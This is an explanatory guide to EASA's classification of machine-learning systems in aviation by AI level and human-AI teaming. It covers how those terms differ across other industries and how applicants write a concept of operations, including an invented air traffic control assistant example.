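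The practice should include cases in which the AI is right and the pilot is wrong. If every planted error is the AI's, pilots will learn to reject its proposals, yet in the experiments on smaller crews a human chose the wrong airport.

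## Choosing the level for a system, and what other industries mean by the same words

EASA chose the levels for the radio tool, the approach assistant and Proxima when it wrote them up as examples. A company with a new system has to choose the level itself. In Objective CL-01 of Issue 02, EASA asks the applicant to place the system on its scale from 1A to 3B and to justify the choice. The level helps determine which other objectives apply, so a wrong choice leads the applicant to gather the wrong evidence.

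### The classification rules

The applicant judges what the system contributes to each high-level task it has listed for each end user, such as descending the aircraft. It leaves out tasks that a person performs alone or that belong to subsystems without machine learning. A conventional autopilot on the same flight deck therefore does not raise the level of a traffic display that uses machine learning.

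EASA warns applicants not to split the system into small functions, because that can produce a level that is too high. Suppose a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image also chooses, many times a second, which part of the image to examine. No pilot oversees that choice, so on its own it would look like a non-supervised automatic decision, which is Level 3B. But the pilot only receives a picture with the runway marked. The aid belongs at Level 1 because its high-level task is to help the pilot find the runway.

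A system that contributes to several high-level tasks takes the highest level it reaches in any of them. If one product forecasts turbulence (1A), proposes a new route (1B) and configures the aircraft for the approach once the pilot has decided to begin it (2A), the whole product is 2A. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

These rules work together only if the high-level tasks are defined first by the applicant, who has some freedom in how to do so. For example, Boeing's auto-taxi system sends readbacks to ground control without a pilot's approval. If the high-level task is taxiing to the gate, the readback is a small function within it and the system is 2A. If communicating with ground control is a separate high-level task, the AI has some authority in that task, which suggests 2B.

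The applicant also decides where the system ends, following its own domain's definition of a system under Objective CO-03. EASA cites an aircraft standard that defines a system as related items arranged to perform specific functions, whereas the EU's air traffic rules include procedures and people as well as equipment. Suppose a supplier sells controllers a conflict probe, which only informs them, together with a tool that transmits clearances automatically. The package is at least 2A if it counts as one system, but if the tools count separately, the probe stays at 1A and faces fewer requirements. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the transmitting tool uses the probe's output, because if it does, treating them as separate systems is hard to defend.

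### A level that stays the same in flight

Many automation scales allow the level to change during an operation, for example when a component fails, but EASA's AI level is static. A virtual co-pilot that has lost its speech function and can only set the flaps on command is still a 2B system, because the level reflects the most it can do.

EASA does this because all aviation domains need one consistent reference for deciding how much assurance a system requires. This makes sense for developers, who have to show that the most demanding mode works even if crews seldom use it. It is less helpful to crews, because a pilot who knows that a system is 2B still does not know whether it may act without asking at a given moment. The pilot has to learn that from the display and from training in each mode.

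### One system, several teaming entries

The teaming level describes how a person works with the system, so it can differ between people who use the same product. An imaginary rerouting system forecasts the weather for both the pilot and the airline dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground and follows them until they land. Once the pilot has chosen a new route, the system also enters it into the flight management system and starts the turn. The system is classified as 2A, and the teaming level is cooperation for the pilot and none for the dispatcher.

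Only some combinations are possible under the rule about taking the highest level. EASA does not list them, but they follow from its definitions, apart from a few boundary cases.

| AI level of the system | Possible teaming entries |
|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | None for every end user |
| 2A | Cooperation for at least one end user, cooperation or none for the others |
| 2B | Collaboration for at least one end user, any of the three for the others |

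People who don't team with the system themselves still need to know what it does with others. If a training department works from the system's level, it may put the dispatcher through the pilot's course, with practice in vetoing actions that a dispatcher can neither see nor stop. If it works from the dispatcher's own level, "none", it may teach the dispatcher to read forecasts and leave out what the system does in the cockpit. The dispatcher could then spend several minutes arranging fuel and gates for a route the aircraft has already left.

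CO-01 calls for a single indication per end user, so it is also unclear what to record for a person whose level of teaming changes. A pilot may collaborate with a system until a sensor fails, then cooperate with it for the rest of the flight because it has fallen back to a fixed division of tasks. The safest entry would give the higher level and describe the fallback, because the pilot has to be competent at both levels.

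### The difficult boundaries

#### Between 1B and 2A

The automatic landing is clearly 2A because the system itself decides whether to continue, whereas a system that only displayed the advice "continue" would be 1B.

Classification is harder when the person decides and the machine acts. EASA puts the approach assistant at 2A on that basis. However, under the note that allows some Level 1 systems to act automatically, doing so does not affect their level. The note covers the version of the radio tool that sends an accepted frequency straight to the avionics, so that tool can stay at 1B even though, like the assistant, it carries out the pilot's decision.

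The two examples can plausibly be reconciled by EASA's wording for 2A, which refers to a "course of actions". The approach assistant performs a series of actions over several minutes, and the pilot has to monitor them. The radio changes once, to a frequency the pilot has just checked. An applicant could therefore ask whether the operator still has anything to supervise after making the decision. This test is not EASA's, but it separates the two examples correctly and shows when training in monitoring becomes necessary.

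#### Between 2A and 2B

Systems at both levels can decide and act automatically, but 2B adds some authority for the system itself, shared situation awareness and the reassignment of tasks. The virtual co-pilot has all three, so it is easy to classify as 2B.

Suppose a tool sends speed instructions to landing aircraft without the controller's approval, under a fixed division of work. It has its own authority, as a 2B system does, but it fits 2A better in that it does not negotiate or reassign anything. EASA's advice for doubtful cases would place it at 2B, and the developer would then have to meet objectives on shared awareness and negotiation that were written for a very different machine. In the auto-taxi case, EASA instead chose the closest match.

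The higher level is the better choice for the speed tool because a wrong speed instruction can bring two aircraft too close together before the controller notices, whereas the crew can correct a wrong readback by radio. The applicant could then try to show in its justification that the objectives on negotiation do not apply. Whichever level is chosen, the controller's course has to cover which instructions the tool sends without the controller's approval.

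#### Between 2B and 3A

This boundary separates an end user who can intervene in everything from one who steps in after an alert, like the drone supervisor in EASA's example.

Suppose a drone chooses its own path around obstacles, making one choice every 30 seconds. An operator with one drone can follow each choice and stop it. An operator with 20 drones faces 40 choices a minute and can only wait for alerts. EASA draws the boundary between Levels 2 and 3A partly by how much oversight the end user actually performs, so the single drone is Level 2 and the fleet is 3A, even if the software is identical and the operator has a stop button for every drone. The applicant therefore has to state the largest fleet that one person may supervise, because the level depends on it.

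The operator's distance from the system does not determine the level either, although EASA describes level 3A as operating under remote monitoring. A pilot who steers a single drone by video from the ground makes every decision and keeps full authority.

EASA also allows the 3A end user to return to full or partial authority when events require it. The fleet supervisor may have to take over one drone and work closely with it while 19 others continue. The system remains 3A throughout, but the supervisor also needs Level 2 skills and has to apply them to a drone they were not watching a moment earlier.

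### Loose ends in Issue 02

EASA uses "directed" inconsistently. Its table of AI levels describes 2A as "directed decision and automatic action implementation", which suggests that only the action is automatic. But in the text before the table, EASA treats "directed" as one of four kinds of automatic function, and in its boundary rules it calls the 2A decision automatic too. The reading that fits all three passages is that a 2A system may decide by itself as long as the operator can check and reverse every decision. Someone who read only the table might wrongly conclude that a system that can decide by itself to continue a landing is above 2A.

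EASA also describes collaboration in two ways. The introduction to Issue 02 describes it as joint work on a predefined shared goal, in which the two parties solve a problem together and can reassign tasks. This description does not mention authority. In the boundary rules, the first mark of a 2B system is that it takes over some authority for decisions. An assistant that discusses every plan with the pilot and never acts without approval would meet only the first description, because the pilot would keep full authority. The speed tool meets only the second.

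The newer texts have not settled either point, because both texts are still proposals. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to respond to the AI Act's requirements, not to clarify the definitions in a concept paper.

Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026, is more likely to deal with the definitions. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA now draws the boundaries by asking whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. These criteria are clearer than the rules in Issue 02, but they do not clearly assign the approach assistant a level, because the pilot makes the decision, as at Level 1, while the system carries it out, as at Level 2. The post's description of collaboration differs little from the introduction to Issue 02. Until EASA publishes a final text, applicants will have to resolve these ambiguities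 in the justification that CL-01 requires.

### Criticality is a separate scale

The AI level measures how much work and authority a system takes over. Aviation uses separate assurance levels, based on how much harm a failure could do, to set how strict the development process must be. Aircraft equipment has development assurance levels (DAL) from A to E. Level A is for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, and B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures. Air traffic systems use software assurance levels (SWAL), of which 1 is the strictest, or a similar scale called AL.

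A system's AI level and its assurance class vary independently. A learned estimate of airspeed on a pilot's main display would be only Level 1A, because it only informs the pilot. Yet the crew of Air France flight 447 lost control after their airspeed readings became unreliable, so such an estimate could belong in a very strict assurance class. A system that dims the cabin lights for landing acts by itself, which is a feature of Level 2A, but its failure would only be a nuisance. EASA made the same distinction in its September 2026 conference paper, where it wanted assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI.

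In Issue 02, EASA set limits on criticality that apply at every AI level. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, it would initially accept no machine-learning component containing items at DAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1 to 3. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only DAL D, SWAL 4 and AL 5. EASA set these limits because it had little operational experience with the guidance and, for some demanding objectives, no agreed way to show compliance.

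In Issue 02, EASA also ruled out lowering the assurance level of an item inside a machine-learning component, even if an independent item backs it up. Designers of conventional equipment can sometimes justify a lower level with such a backup.

These limits still stand in the latest final text, although EASA promised to revisit them. The blog post on Proposed Issue 03 suggests that the rules may change. It describes strict criticality limits for off-the-shelf models, such as language models, and a new "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The post does not mention whether EASA would still exclude DAL A and B for supervised learning, so a developer planning a system today should assume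 that it would.

Criticality affects training as well, because the expected severity of a failure depends partly on how the operator responds. An applicant might rate a misheard radio frequency as a minor failure, reasoning that the pilot will notice and correct it. If pilots in service do not check the display, the failure is worse than its rating implies, and the developer has worked to too low a standard.

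### What other industries call teaming and collaboration

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, set out notional levels of AI in its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. Above a level for no AI, these are insight, collaboration, operation and fully autonomous. At the "collaboration" level, algorithms make recommendations that could affect plant safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. EASA would call this decision support, or Level 1B, so an aviation record would have the entry "none" for a nuclear operator who "collaborates" with an AI in the NRC's sense.

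The US Air Force also uses "teaming" broadly. In 2025 it ran the third experiment in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, with Canadian and British operators. Seven teams, six of them from industry, tested software that drafts courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with the refuelling and other support it needs. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems produced options in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best system's options were viable, compared with 48% of people's. People still made the final decisions, so this too is Level 1B.

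The numbers deserve some caution because they are initial results from the Air Force's public affairs office and compare the best machine with typical human performance. The simulation could not model weather fully, so staff announced its effects by hand. One participant described some of the AI's drafts as roughly 80% solutions. A person who needs 19 minutes to build a plan probably cannot check one properly in the few seconds after it appears, so the main skill to train is the rapid review of a finished plan, which the word "teaming" does not suggest. This use of "teaming" extends beyond one experiment. Aerospace America's review of 2025, written by a committee on human-machine teaming, listed rapid decision guidance for humans among the field's growing areas in defence.

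SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person may stop watching but must take over on request. The numbers partly match EASA's, but they apply to whichever feature is in use. A car moves from Level 3 to Level 2 when the driver switches from a Level 3 feature to a Level 2 feature, whereas an aircraft system keeps its EASA level permanently.

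The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed how its treaties apply to autonomous ships. The degrees depend largely on where the people are. At degree one, seafarers on board run a ship with automated processes and decision support. At degree two, someone elsewhere controls the ship while seafarers remain on board. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely with nobody on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions. A ship can move between degrees on a single voyage. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for such ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one later. The degrees were a tool for reviewing existing law, so a training plan for a ship should take its terms from the code.

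The table compares the terms most likely to cause confusion. The last column is an interpretation, because none of these bodies publishes a conversion to EASA's levels.

| Scheme and term | Who decides | Who acts | Nearest EASA level and teaming entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, "collaboration" | The person and the AI, which decides some matters alone | Both | 2B, collaboration |
| NRC, "collaboration" | The person, after a recommendation | The person | 1B, none |
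| NRC, "operation" | The AI, under human oversight | The AI | 2A to 3A, depending on the oversight |
| US Air Force, "human-machine teaming" in the 2025 trial | People, from the AI's drafts | People | 1B, none |
| SAE Level 2 | The car, while the driver watches constantly | The car | 2A, cooperation |
| SAE Level 3 | The car, until it asks the person to take over | The car | 3A, outside the scope of Issue 02 |
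| IMO degree one | Mostly the crew, with decision support | The crew and automated systems | 1A to 2A, none or cooperation |
| IMO degree two | An operator elsewhere, or software | The ship, under remote control | No equivalent, because the degree depends on location |

### When a training plan crosses industries

Suppose an airline buys a course on "collaborating with AI" that a supplier developed for nuclear control rooms. The course would teach operators to question a recommendation and compare it with plant data before carrying it out or refusing it. These skills are useful, but a pilot working with a 2B system also has to hand tasks over explicitly, keep track of who holds them and notice decisions the system made alone. A pilot with only the nuclear course would expect a recommendation before any action. If the AI extended the airbrakes without asking, the pilot might mistake this for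 a fault and counteract it.

The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. If an operator learned collaboration from an aviation course and then moved to a control room where the AI only recommends, they could assume that the system had taken on a task. For example, the display might recommend closing a valve while the operator, busy with another alarm, waited for the system to close it.

Level numbers can also cause confusion between industries. A driver at SAE Level 3 sits in the one vehicle that may need help and can look up at the road. EASA's fleet supervisor has to find out which of many drones raised the alert and what it was doing. Practice in taking over a car would help the supervisor react to the alert, but not understand a situation that nobody was watching.

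The term "operational design domain" (ODD) means different things in driving and aviation. In J3016, it is the set of conditions in which a driving feature can work, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. EASA calls the equivalent for a whole system the operational domain (OD) and uses "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the machine-learning component inside it. A training writer who followed road practice and taught pilots the "ODD" might give them ranges of image brightness and camera angle instead of the weather conditions in which they may switch the system on.

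The same confusion can arise within aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the training industry, labels all of Level 2 "human-AI collaboration" and then labels 2A "cooperation". Someone who remembered only the heading might order the collaboration course for pilots who work with an approach assistant. The pilots would practise negotiation, which the assistant does not support, and could get too little practice in monitoring it.

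EASA offered its approach to Asian and Pacific regulators as a set of reference points, not a model to copy unchanged. A training department could take the same attitude and compare jobs instead of labels. For each operator, it would establish who makes the decision, who carries it out, whether the division of work can change during the operation, and whether the operator has to watch throughout or only respond to alerts. On these points, an Air Force planner reviewing drafted routes and a crew with a diversion adviser have much the same job. Both could therefore use the same exercises in spotting a flawed plan, although one record has "teaming" in its title and the other has "none".

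## Writing the concept of operations: tasks, limits and assumptions about operators

To compare jobs instead of labels, a training department needs a description of each job, which in aviation is the concept of operations (ConOps). The applicant starts with the end users it listed under Objective CO-01, including their teaming levels and assumed training, then works through Objectives CO-02 to CO-06 of Issue 02. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that other authorities ask applicants about a system's function, operating limits and human role before discussing detailed approval routes.

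### Goals, tasks and the edge of the system

Under CO-02, the applicant lists each end user's goals and the high-level tasks they will carry out with the system. EASA does not want a breakdown of every step the software performs. For an airline dispatcher using a rerouting system, "replan the fuel after a change of route" is at about the right level. "Read the fuel forecast" is only a step within that task, and "keep the flight safe" is too broad to derive a division of work from.

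CO-02 does not require the applicant to record who holds each goal, although the teaming levels depend on this. Marking each goal "operator's" or "shared" would take a minute and expose some mistakes, such as an entry that claims collaboration but has no shared goal.

The system boundary under CO-03 matters in air traffic control because the system there includes procedures and people. A service provider has to manage a change to any of these parts under its change procedures, and the authority approves the complete change. For example, if a controllers' tool relies on a second person to confirm its alerts, a provider that later removes that person has changed the system, even if the software is the same.

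The applicant also divides the system into subsystems, at least one of which contains machine learning. That subsystem includes the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the learned model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

### What the document contains

CO-04 covers the ConOps itself. EASA expects it to include:

- the end users from CO-01
- their goals and high-level tasks from CO-02
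- operational scenarios, written from the end user's point of view and covering the high-level tasks
- the allocation scheme, which divides the high-level tasks into as many smaller tasks as necessary
- the way end users interact with the system, which follows from the allocation
- the operational domain, with its specific limits and conditions
- risks the applicant has already identified, with their mitigations and any limitations that result.

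EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event in a given context and aims to fulfil a task. For the dispatcher, the trigger might be a message that the pilot has accepted a new route.

EASA's wording on task allocation is inconsistent. The objective calls for the allocation pattern, while the anticipated means of compliance calls for the allocation scheme. An applicant can supply both for a cooperative system, but only the scheme for a collaborative one, meaning the starting pattern and the rules for changing it.

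The list of risks also contains assumptions about operators. If the applicant lists over-reliance as a risk of the radio tool and "the pilot will cross-check" as the mitigation, it assumes that the pilot has the time and skill to do so. The same assumption should appear in the training entry under CO-01. Otherwise, the airline that trains the pilot may never learn that the safety case depends on it.

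### Operators' input and the functional analysis

Under CO-05, the applicant documents how it collected end users' views and what it did with them. EASA wants end users' representatives to take part in planning, design, validation, verification and approval. In slides on its rulemaking, EASA notes that CO-05 covers the acceptability of the ConOps. Operators should therefore be able to comment on the whole concept as well as the display.

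Such comments can be unwelcome. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a report from an EU-funded project, describes a tool that warns airline crews by text when their approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reviewed the tool and concluded that it would be nice to have but would not contribute to pilots' initial decisions.

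The pilots' view is not conclusive, because unstable approaches still contribute significantly to runway incidents. Some crews may recognise an unstable approach and continue anyway. A warning would then help little, and the developers would need a different high-level task, such as deciding to go around. It is therefore better to consult operators before the ConOps is final.

CO-06 is the functional analysis, in which the applicant breaks down the system's functions and assigns each one to a component. EASA treats this as a separate activity alongside the ConOps. The radio tool might clean up the audio, recognise the digits, check that the number is a possible aviation frequency, and display it. Of these functions, probably only the recognition needs a learned model. The check is an ordinary rule that would block 193.45 but accept a wrong number inside the aviation band. The analysis therefore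 shows which errors can still reach the pilot. It also supports the functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what could happen if each function failed.

### The operational domain and the ODD

The operational domain (OD) of the whole system covers conditions such as geography and weather. Aviation has long recorded such conditions, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for AI. The term will probably outlast the concept paper, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that the operational domain is one of the subjects the 2025 rule proposal focuses on.

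The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the AI/ML constituent. For example, the OD of a camera-based landing aid might include daylight landings in visibility of at least five kilometres. A learned model receives pixels, so its engineers must restate those conditions as ranges of brightness, contrast and runway size in the image. They also add conditions that come from the equipment, such as blur or a dirty lens. Pilots use the OD to decide whether to switch the aid on, while engineers use the ODD to choose the data and monitor the inputs in service.

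Some limits depend on others. The crosswind limit, for example, is lower on a slippery runway. EASA notes that the range of one operating parameter may depend on the value of another, and expects the operational domain (OD) to take this into account. An applicant that lists "crosswind up to 30 knots" and "wet or dry runways" as independent entries is claiming that the system works in every combination of the two, including a 30-knot crosswind on a wet runway.

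### Why the ConOps decides the training data

Engineers derive the ODD largely from the ConOps and the OD, then collect data to cover the conditions in the ODD. EASA therefore calls a precise ConOps essential for gathering enough representative data for training, validation and testing.

An omission from the ConOps is hard to detect later because it affects all three data sets. If nobody writing the ConOps for the landing aid thought of snow-covered runways, the engineers would collect no pictures of them for training, and probably none for the test either. The model would pass its test and could then fail in snow.

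The unstable-approach tool has a narrower version of the problem, because its developers used flight data from the Airbus A320 fleets of airlines such as Iberia and Pegasus, at specific airports. According to the CAA's review, approach speeds vary with aircraft weight, weather and airport elevation, and the data do not fully cover this variation. The review acknowledges that approaches resemble each other, since most airports use the same three-degree descent path, but recommends further research before the model is applied more widely. The ConOps would need to state this limit for airlines flying other aircraft types, because the warnings would look the same in their cockpits.

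### Why scenarios must include degraded modes

EASA wants scenarios to cover both normal operation and degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. A system can degrade because it leaves its operational domain. It can also degrade because a component fails while every condition is inside the domain, for example when a microphone breaks on a quiet radio channel.

In normal scenarios, the operator of a cooperative system mostly watches and confirms. The difficult tasks, such as finding out what the system left unfinished, appear only in degraded scenarios. An applicant who writes only normal scenarios will therefore describe an easier job than the operator has and will probably assume too little training.

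The safety assessment also depends on the scenarios in the ConOps. EASA places the functional hazard assessment in the context of the ConOps and expects applicants to analyse and mitigate the effects of input from outside the OD or ODD. An engineer rating the failure of a function needs to know what the operator would be doing when it fails and how soon the operator could take over.

### A worked case from collision avoidance

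EASA sets these objectives without prescribing tools or methods. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed a method and tried it on one system. The case described here comes from their preprint, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025). A journal published the peer-reviewed version under the same title (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

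The method has five steps: the ConOps, the OD, the functional decomposition, the ODD, and the choice of model architecture and inputs. In the ConOps, the developers describe the current system and justify the change, then describe the new system, the task allocation and the scenarios. For the OD, Werner and colleagues borrow a table format from a standard for automated road vehicles. Each row names a condition, marks it as included or excluded, and gives a value with its unit. The table groups the conditions into scenery (such as airspace), environment (such as weather) and dynamic elements (such as other aircraft). The ODD uses the same format with two more columns, for the distribution of the data and the sensor that supplies them.

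The test case was PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid an imminent mid-air collision. Existing designs look up the advice in tables too large to store easily on certified avionics. PYCASX compresses these tables with neural networks and would use small conventional tables to correct the compression errors. Pilots judge whether the advice is safe to follow and then carry it out, so the system would be Level 1B.

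The functional decomposition limited machine learning to choosing the advice. Ordinary components located the aircraft, resolved conflicting advice, and drove the display and speaker. The OD included class C airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet per minute.

The ODD for vertical advice shows how refinement works. This component needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so the researchers replaced absolute altitude with that difference. They derived its range from the old limits. The system looks 60 seconds ahead, and two aircraft each moving vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet a minute close 10,000 feet in that time, so the difference ranges from minus 10,000 to plus 10,000 feet. The researchers note that an ODD can be wider than the OD, because a model may be more stable if it learns from a broader range of data.

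#### What the case left out

Werner and colleagues report that the method fully met 72.2% of the requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly met the rest. Their table marks eight of eleven requirements as complete. Two of the three partial ones are the identification of end users and the users' goals, so the method is weakest on the part of the ConOps that concerns people. The researchers quote CO-01 without its two parentheses, which ask for the teaming level and the assumed training.

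An important assumption about the pilot appears in the ODD instead. The researchers set the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, as earlier studies of such systems had done. They recognise that a system must allow for this delay to give its advice early enough. In the vertical example, a pilot who needs five seconds to respond would use up more than 800 feet of the separation. Zero is convenient for a compression experiment, but an applicant who copied it would certify the system on the false assumption that pilots respond instantly. Anyone reviewing a ConOps should therefore also check the technical tables for assumptions about operators.

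Two other entries would cause trouble in service. The OD excludes "any" adverse weather, and the method prohibits operating the system in excluded conditions. Without a definition of "adverse", a crew could not tell whether they must switch off their collision warnings in moderate turbulence. The second entry has the system announce the strongest advice when several aircraft are close, provided the pieces of advice do not conflict. The published case does not describe what happens if they conflict, although the method calls for scenarios outside the design conditions.

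The table format also cannot express limits that depend on each other, because it allows each included value in combination with every other. Taken literally, the OD covers an airliner at zero knots at 66,000 feet. Including impossible combinations like this does little harm, but including combinations that are possible and unsafe would be dangerous.

The format still improves on what existed before. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for horizontal advice with one for a similar system from MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning. The MLEAP version lists six ranges without units, and the DLR version lists 18 conditions. One of these restricts the other aircraft to aeroplanes, whereas the MLEAP version would allow data from helicopters. The researchers read the MLEAP speeds, which go up to 1,200, as feet per minute. That would make the top speed about 12 knots, so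 the intended unit was almost certainly feet per second, which gives about 711 knots. A column for units would have prevented the confusion.

EASA's meaning was also unclear on two points, so the researchers had to guess. They assumed that the OD should follow practice in other industries, such as carmaking, as well as aviation, and that engineers may derive an ODD only from the system's requirements, not from existing data. They could not complete the column for data distributions, because most distributions depend on data that developers collect later.

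### A regulator's review of a controllers' assistant

The SafeTeam Consortium also developed an assistant for en-route air traffic control, the phase between departure and arrival. The CAA examined it during development, and the consortium has since adopted some of the CAA's recommendations, so some gaps may have been closed.

At the time of the review, the assistant could not detect model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and it did not display confidence levels. The developers had not accounted for differences between regions, such as London and Scottish airspace, or between novice and experienced controllers. Nobody had defined who would be responsible if a decision based on the assistant's output contributed to an incident. The air navigation service provider would have to validate and approve the assistant under its own safety management system.

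Almost all of this missing information belongs in a ConOps. Regional procedures are part of the operational domain, and experience is part of the expected expertise. Even the review is unclear about the high-level task. It describes the assistant as a forecasting tool for planning ahead of the traffic, but also credits it with "advisory tactical interventions", which take place while the controller is handling the aircraft. The ConOps would need different entries for a planner and a controller on duty.

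### A constructed example: one assistant, three concepts

This example of how to write a ConOps is invented, including all its numbers. A software assistant is used in one en-route sector, where an executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps aircraft apart, and a planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The software predicts up to ten minutes ahead when two aircraft will come closer than the required five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and works out a turn or a change of level that prevents it.

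The table shows the concept of operations for each teaming level. The level applies to the executive controller. The planner only reads the assistant's display, so the planner's entry is "none" at all three levels.

| Entry | None (1B) | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The controller's: keep the aircraft apart | The controller's: keep the aircraft apart | Shared: keep the aircraft apart with as few detours as possible |
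| Who detects the conflict | The controller, with the assistant's warnings as support | The assistant, while the controller cross-checks | The assistant for the flights it holds, the controller for the others |
| Who decides | The controller, who may use one of up to three suggestions | The controller accepts or rejects one solution, and the assistant then times the return to the route | The assistant for its own flights, within listed limits. The controller decides in all other cases |
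| Who sends the clearance | The controller, by voice | The assistant, by text message (data link) after the controller accepts | Whoever holds the flight |
| Who may veto | Nobody needs to, because the assistant sends nothing | The controller can cancel any message in the 20 seconds before the assistant sends it | The controller can cancel any message within ten seconds and take back any flight. The assistant can object to the controller's plan but not block it |
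| On leaving the domain | The suggestions disappear and the controller continues | The assistant starts nothing new, and the controller takes over each unfinished solution | The assistant hands back its flights one at a time before the limit |

In the collaborative version, the applicant must define "listed limits". For example, the assistant might be allowed to change a flight's level by up to 2,000 feet if the predicted conflict is at least six minutes away. It would pass any closer conflict to the controller. The assistant would be responsible for at most five flights, and either it or the controller could propose moving a flight to the other.

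For the cooperative version, the applicant also has to decide whether pilots are end users, since a machine would compose and send them text messages. If they are, the ConOps should state how a pilot can question a message and who answers.

#### Linked limits

The next table gives the operational domain, with a column that ties each limit to the conditions in which it applies.

| Condition | Limit | When the limit applies |
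|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | At most 14 | Storms cover no more than a fifth of the sector |
| Aircraft in the sector | At most 9 | Storms cover more than a fifth and no more than two fifths |
| Storm coverage | At most two fifths of the sector | Always |
| Controllers on duty | One executive controller and one planner | Always |
| Radar positions | A new position at least every eight seconds | Always |

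Storm coverage here means the share of the sector's area where the latest weather radar image shows an echo of at least 40 dBZ, a measure of how strongly rain reflects the radar. Setting the limits of 14 aircraft and two-fifths storm coverage in separate rows would have permitted both at once.

Losing a fifth of the space would by itself reduce the limit from 14 aircraft to about 11. The limit is lower than that because pilots ask to fly around storms, so each aircraft needs more clearances and its path is harder to predict. In cooperation, the limit must also leave enough time for checking. The calculation in the section on cooperation showed that this time can run out well before the hour is full.

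These rows determine what data the engineers need. If storms cover more than a fifth of the sector for only 30 hours a year, a year of recordings contains too few examples, so the engineers would have to add simulated storms or use recordings from other sectors. The teaming level also affects the data. In the collaborative version, the model has to predict traffic in which it directs some aircraft and a controller directs the rest. Recordings from a control room that has never used such an assistant contain no traffic of that kind.

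#### A degraded scenario

This scenario is for the cooperative version. The assistant has turned flight A to pass behind flight B and is due to send it back to its route in two minutes. The triggering event is a data link failure. All the conditions in the table are still within their limits.

1. The assistant receives no acknowledgement of its last message. Within ten seconds, it sounds an alert and lists the flights with unfinished turns, the most urgent first.
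2. The controller calls flight A by radio, confirms its heading, and clears it back to its route once it has passed behind flight B.
3. The planner warns the next sector that flight A will arrive late and checks whether any other flight on the list is near the boundary.
4. The assistant continues to display conflicts and suggestions but sends nothing until a technician has confirmed that the link works.

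An aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. If the ConOps didn't assign step 2 to anyone, and three minutes passed before someone noticed, flight A would be 24 nautical miles further along the wrong heading. After step 4, the controller works as in the version with no teaming.

#### Leaving the domain in time

A collaborative assistant should return its flights to the controller before the limit, because nobody has shown that its decisions are sound beyond it. The applicant has to calculate how early the handover must begin. Suppose the controller needs 20 seconds to notice the alert and 12 seconds to take over each of five flights, or 80 seconds in all. If the sector never gains more than one aircraft a minute, an alert when the 13th aircraft enters leaves at least two minutes before the 15th arrives and breaks the limit, which is at least 40 seconds more than the controller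 needs.

The storm limit is harder because counting aircraft gives no warning that it is about to drop. If 13 aircraft are in the sector when storm coverage passes 20%, the limit drops from 14 to 9 and the sector is immediately four aircraft over, although none has entered. Suppose the storms can spread by one percentage point a minute and a new radar image arrives every five minutes. Coverage could grow by five points between images and by more than another point during the handback, so the assistant would have to start handing back flights at 13% coverage whenever there were more than nine aircraft.

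Even a well-timed handback leaves the controller with 13 aircraft, growing storms and no assistant, which is probably the heaviest workload of the day. The ConOps should therefore state how many aircraft controllers can handle unaided in such weather, and who reduces the traffic when storms are forecast. If controllers can't manage a sector without the assistant, it has too many aircraft, however well the assistant performs.

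### Entries that are often vague

Some entries sound complete but contain nothing an assessor can measure. The table contrasts invented examples of these vague entries with versions that could be tested in a simulator trial.

| Question | Vague entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices that a limit has been passed? | "The controller monitors the operational domain." | The assistant counts the aircraft, reads the storm coverage, and sounds an alert within five seconds of reaching a warning value. The planner confirms the alert within 15 seconds. If either data source fails, the assistant treats the limit as passed. |
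| How long does handback take? | "The controller resumes control in good time." | With five flights to take back, at least 95% of handbacks end within 80 seconds, and the controller can state the next action for each flight. |
| What training does the applicant assume? | "Suitably trained controllers." | The controller is qualified for this sector, has handled 13 aircraft in storms without the assistant in the past six months, and has taken back five flights from it in an unannounced exercise. |

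The first vague entry requires the controller to keep a running count of aircraft, estimate storm coverage and remember which limit applies, all while directing traffic. In its September paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and this role is not. The testable version assigns the counting to software. It also covers failures in the software's data, because an assistant with a broken weather feed might otherwise operate as if the skies were clear.

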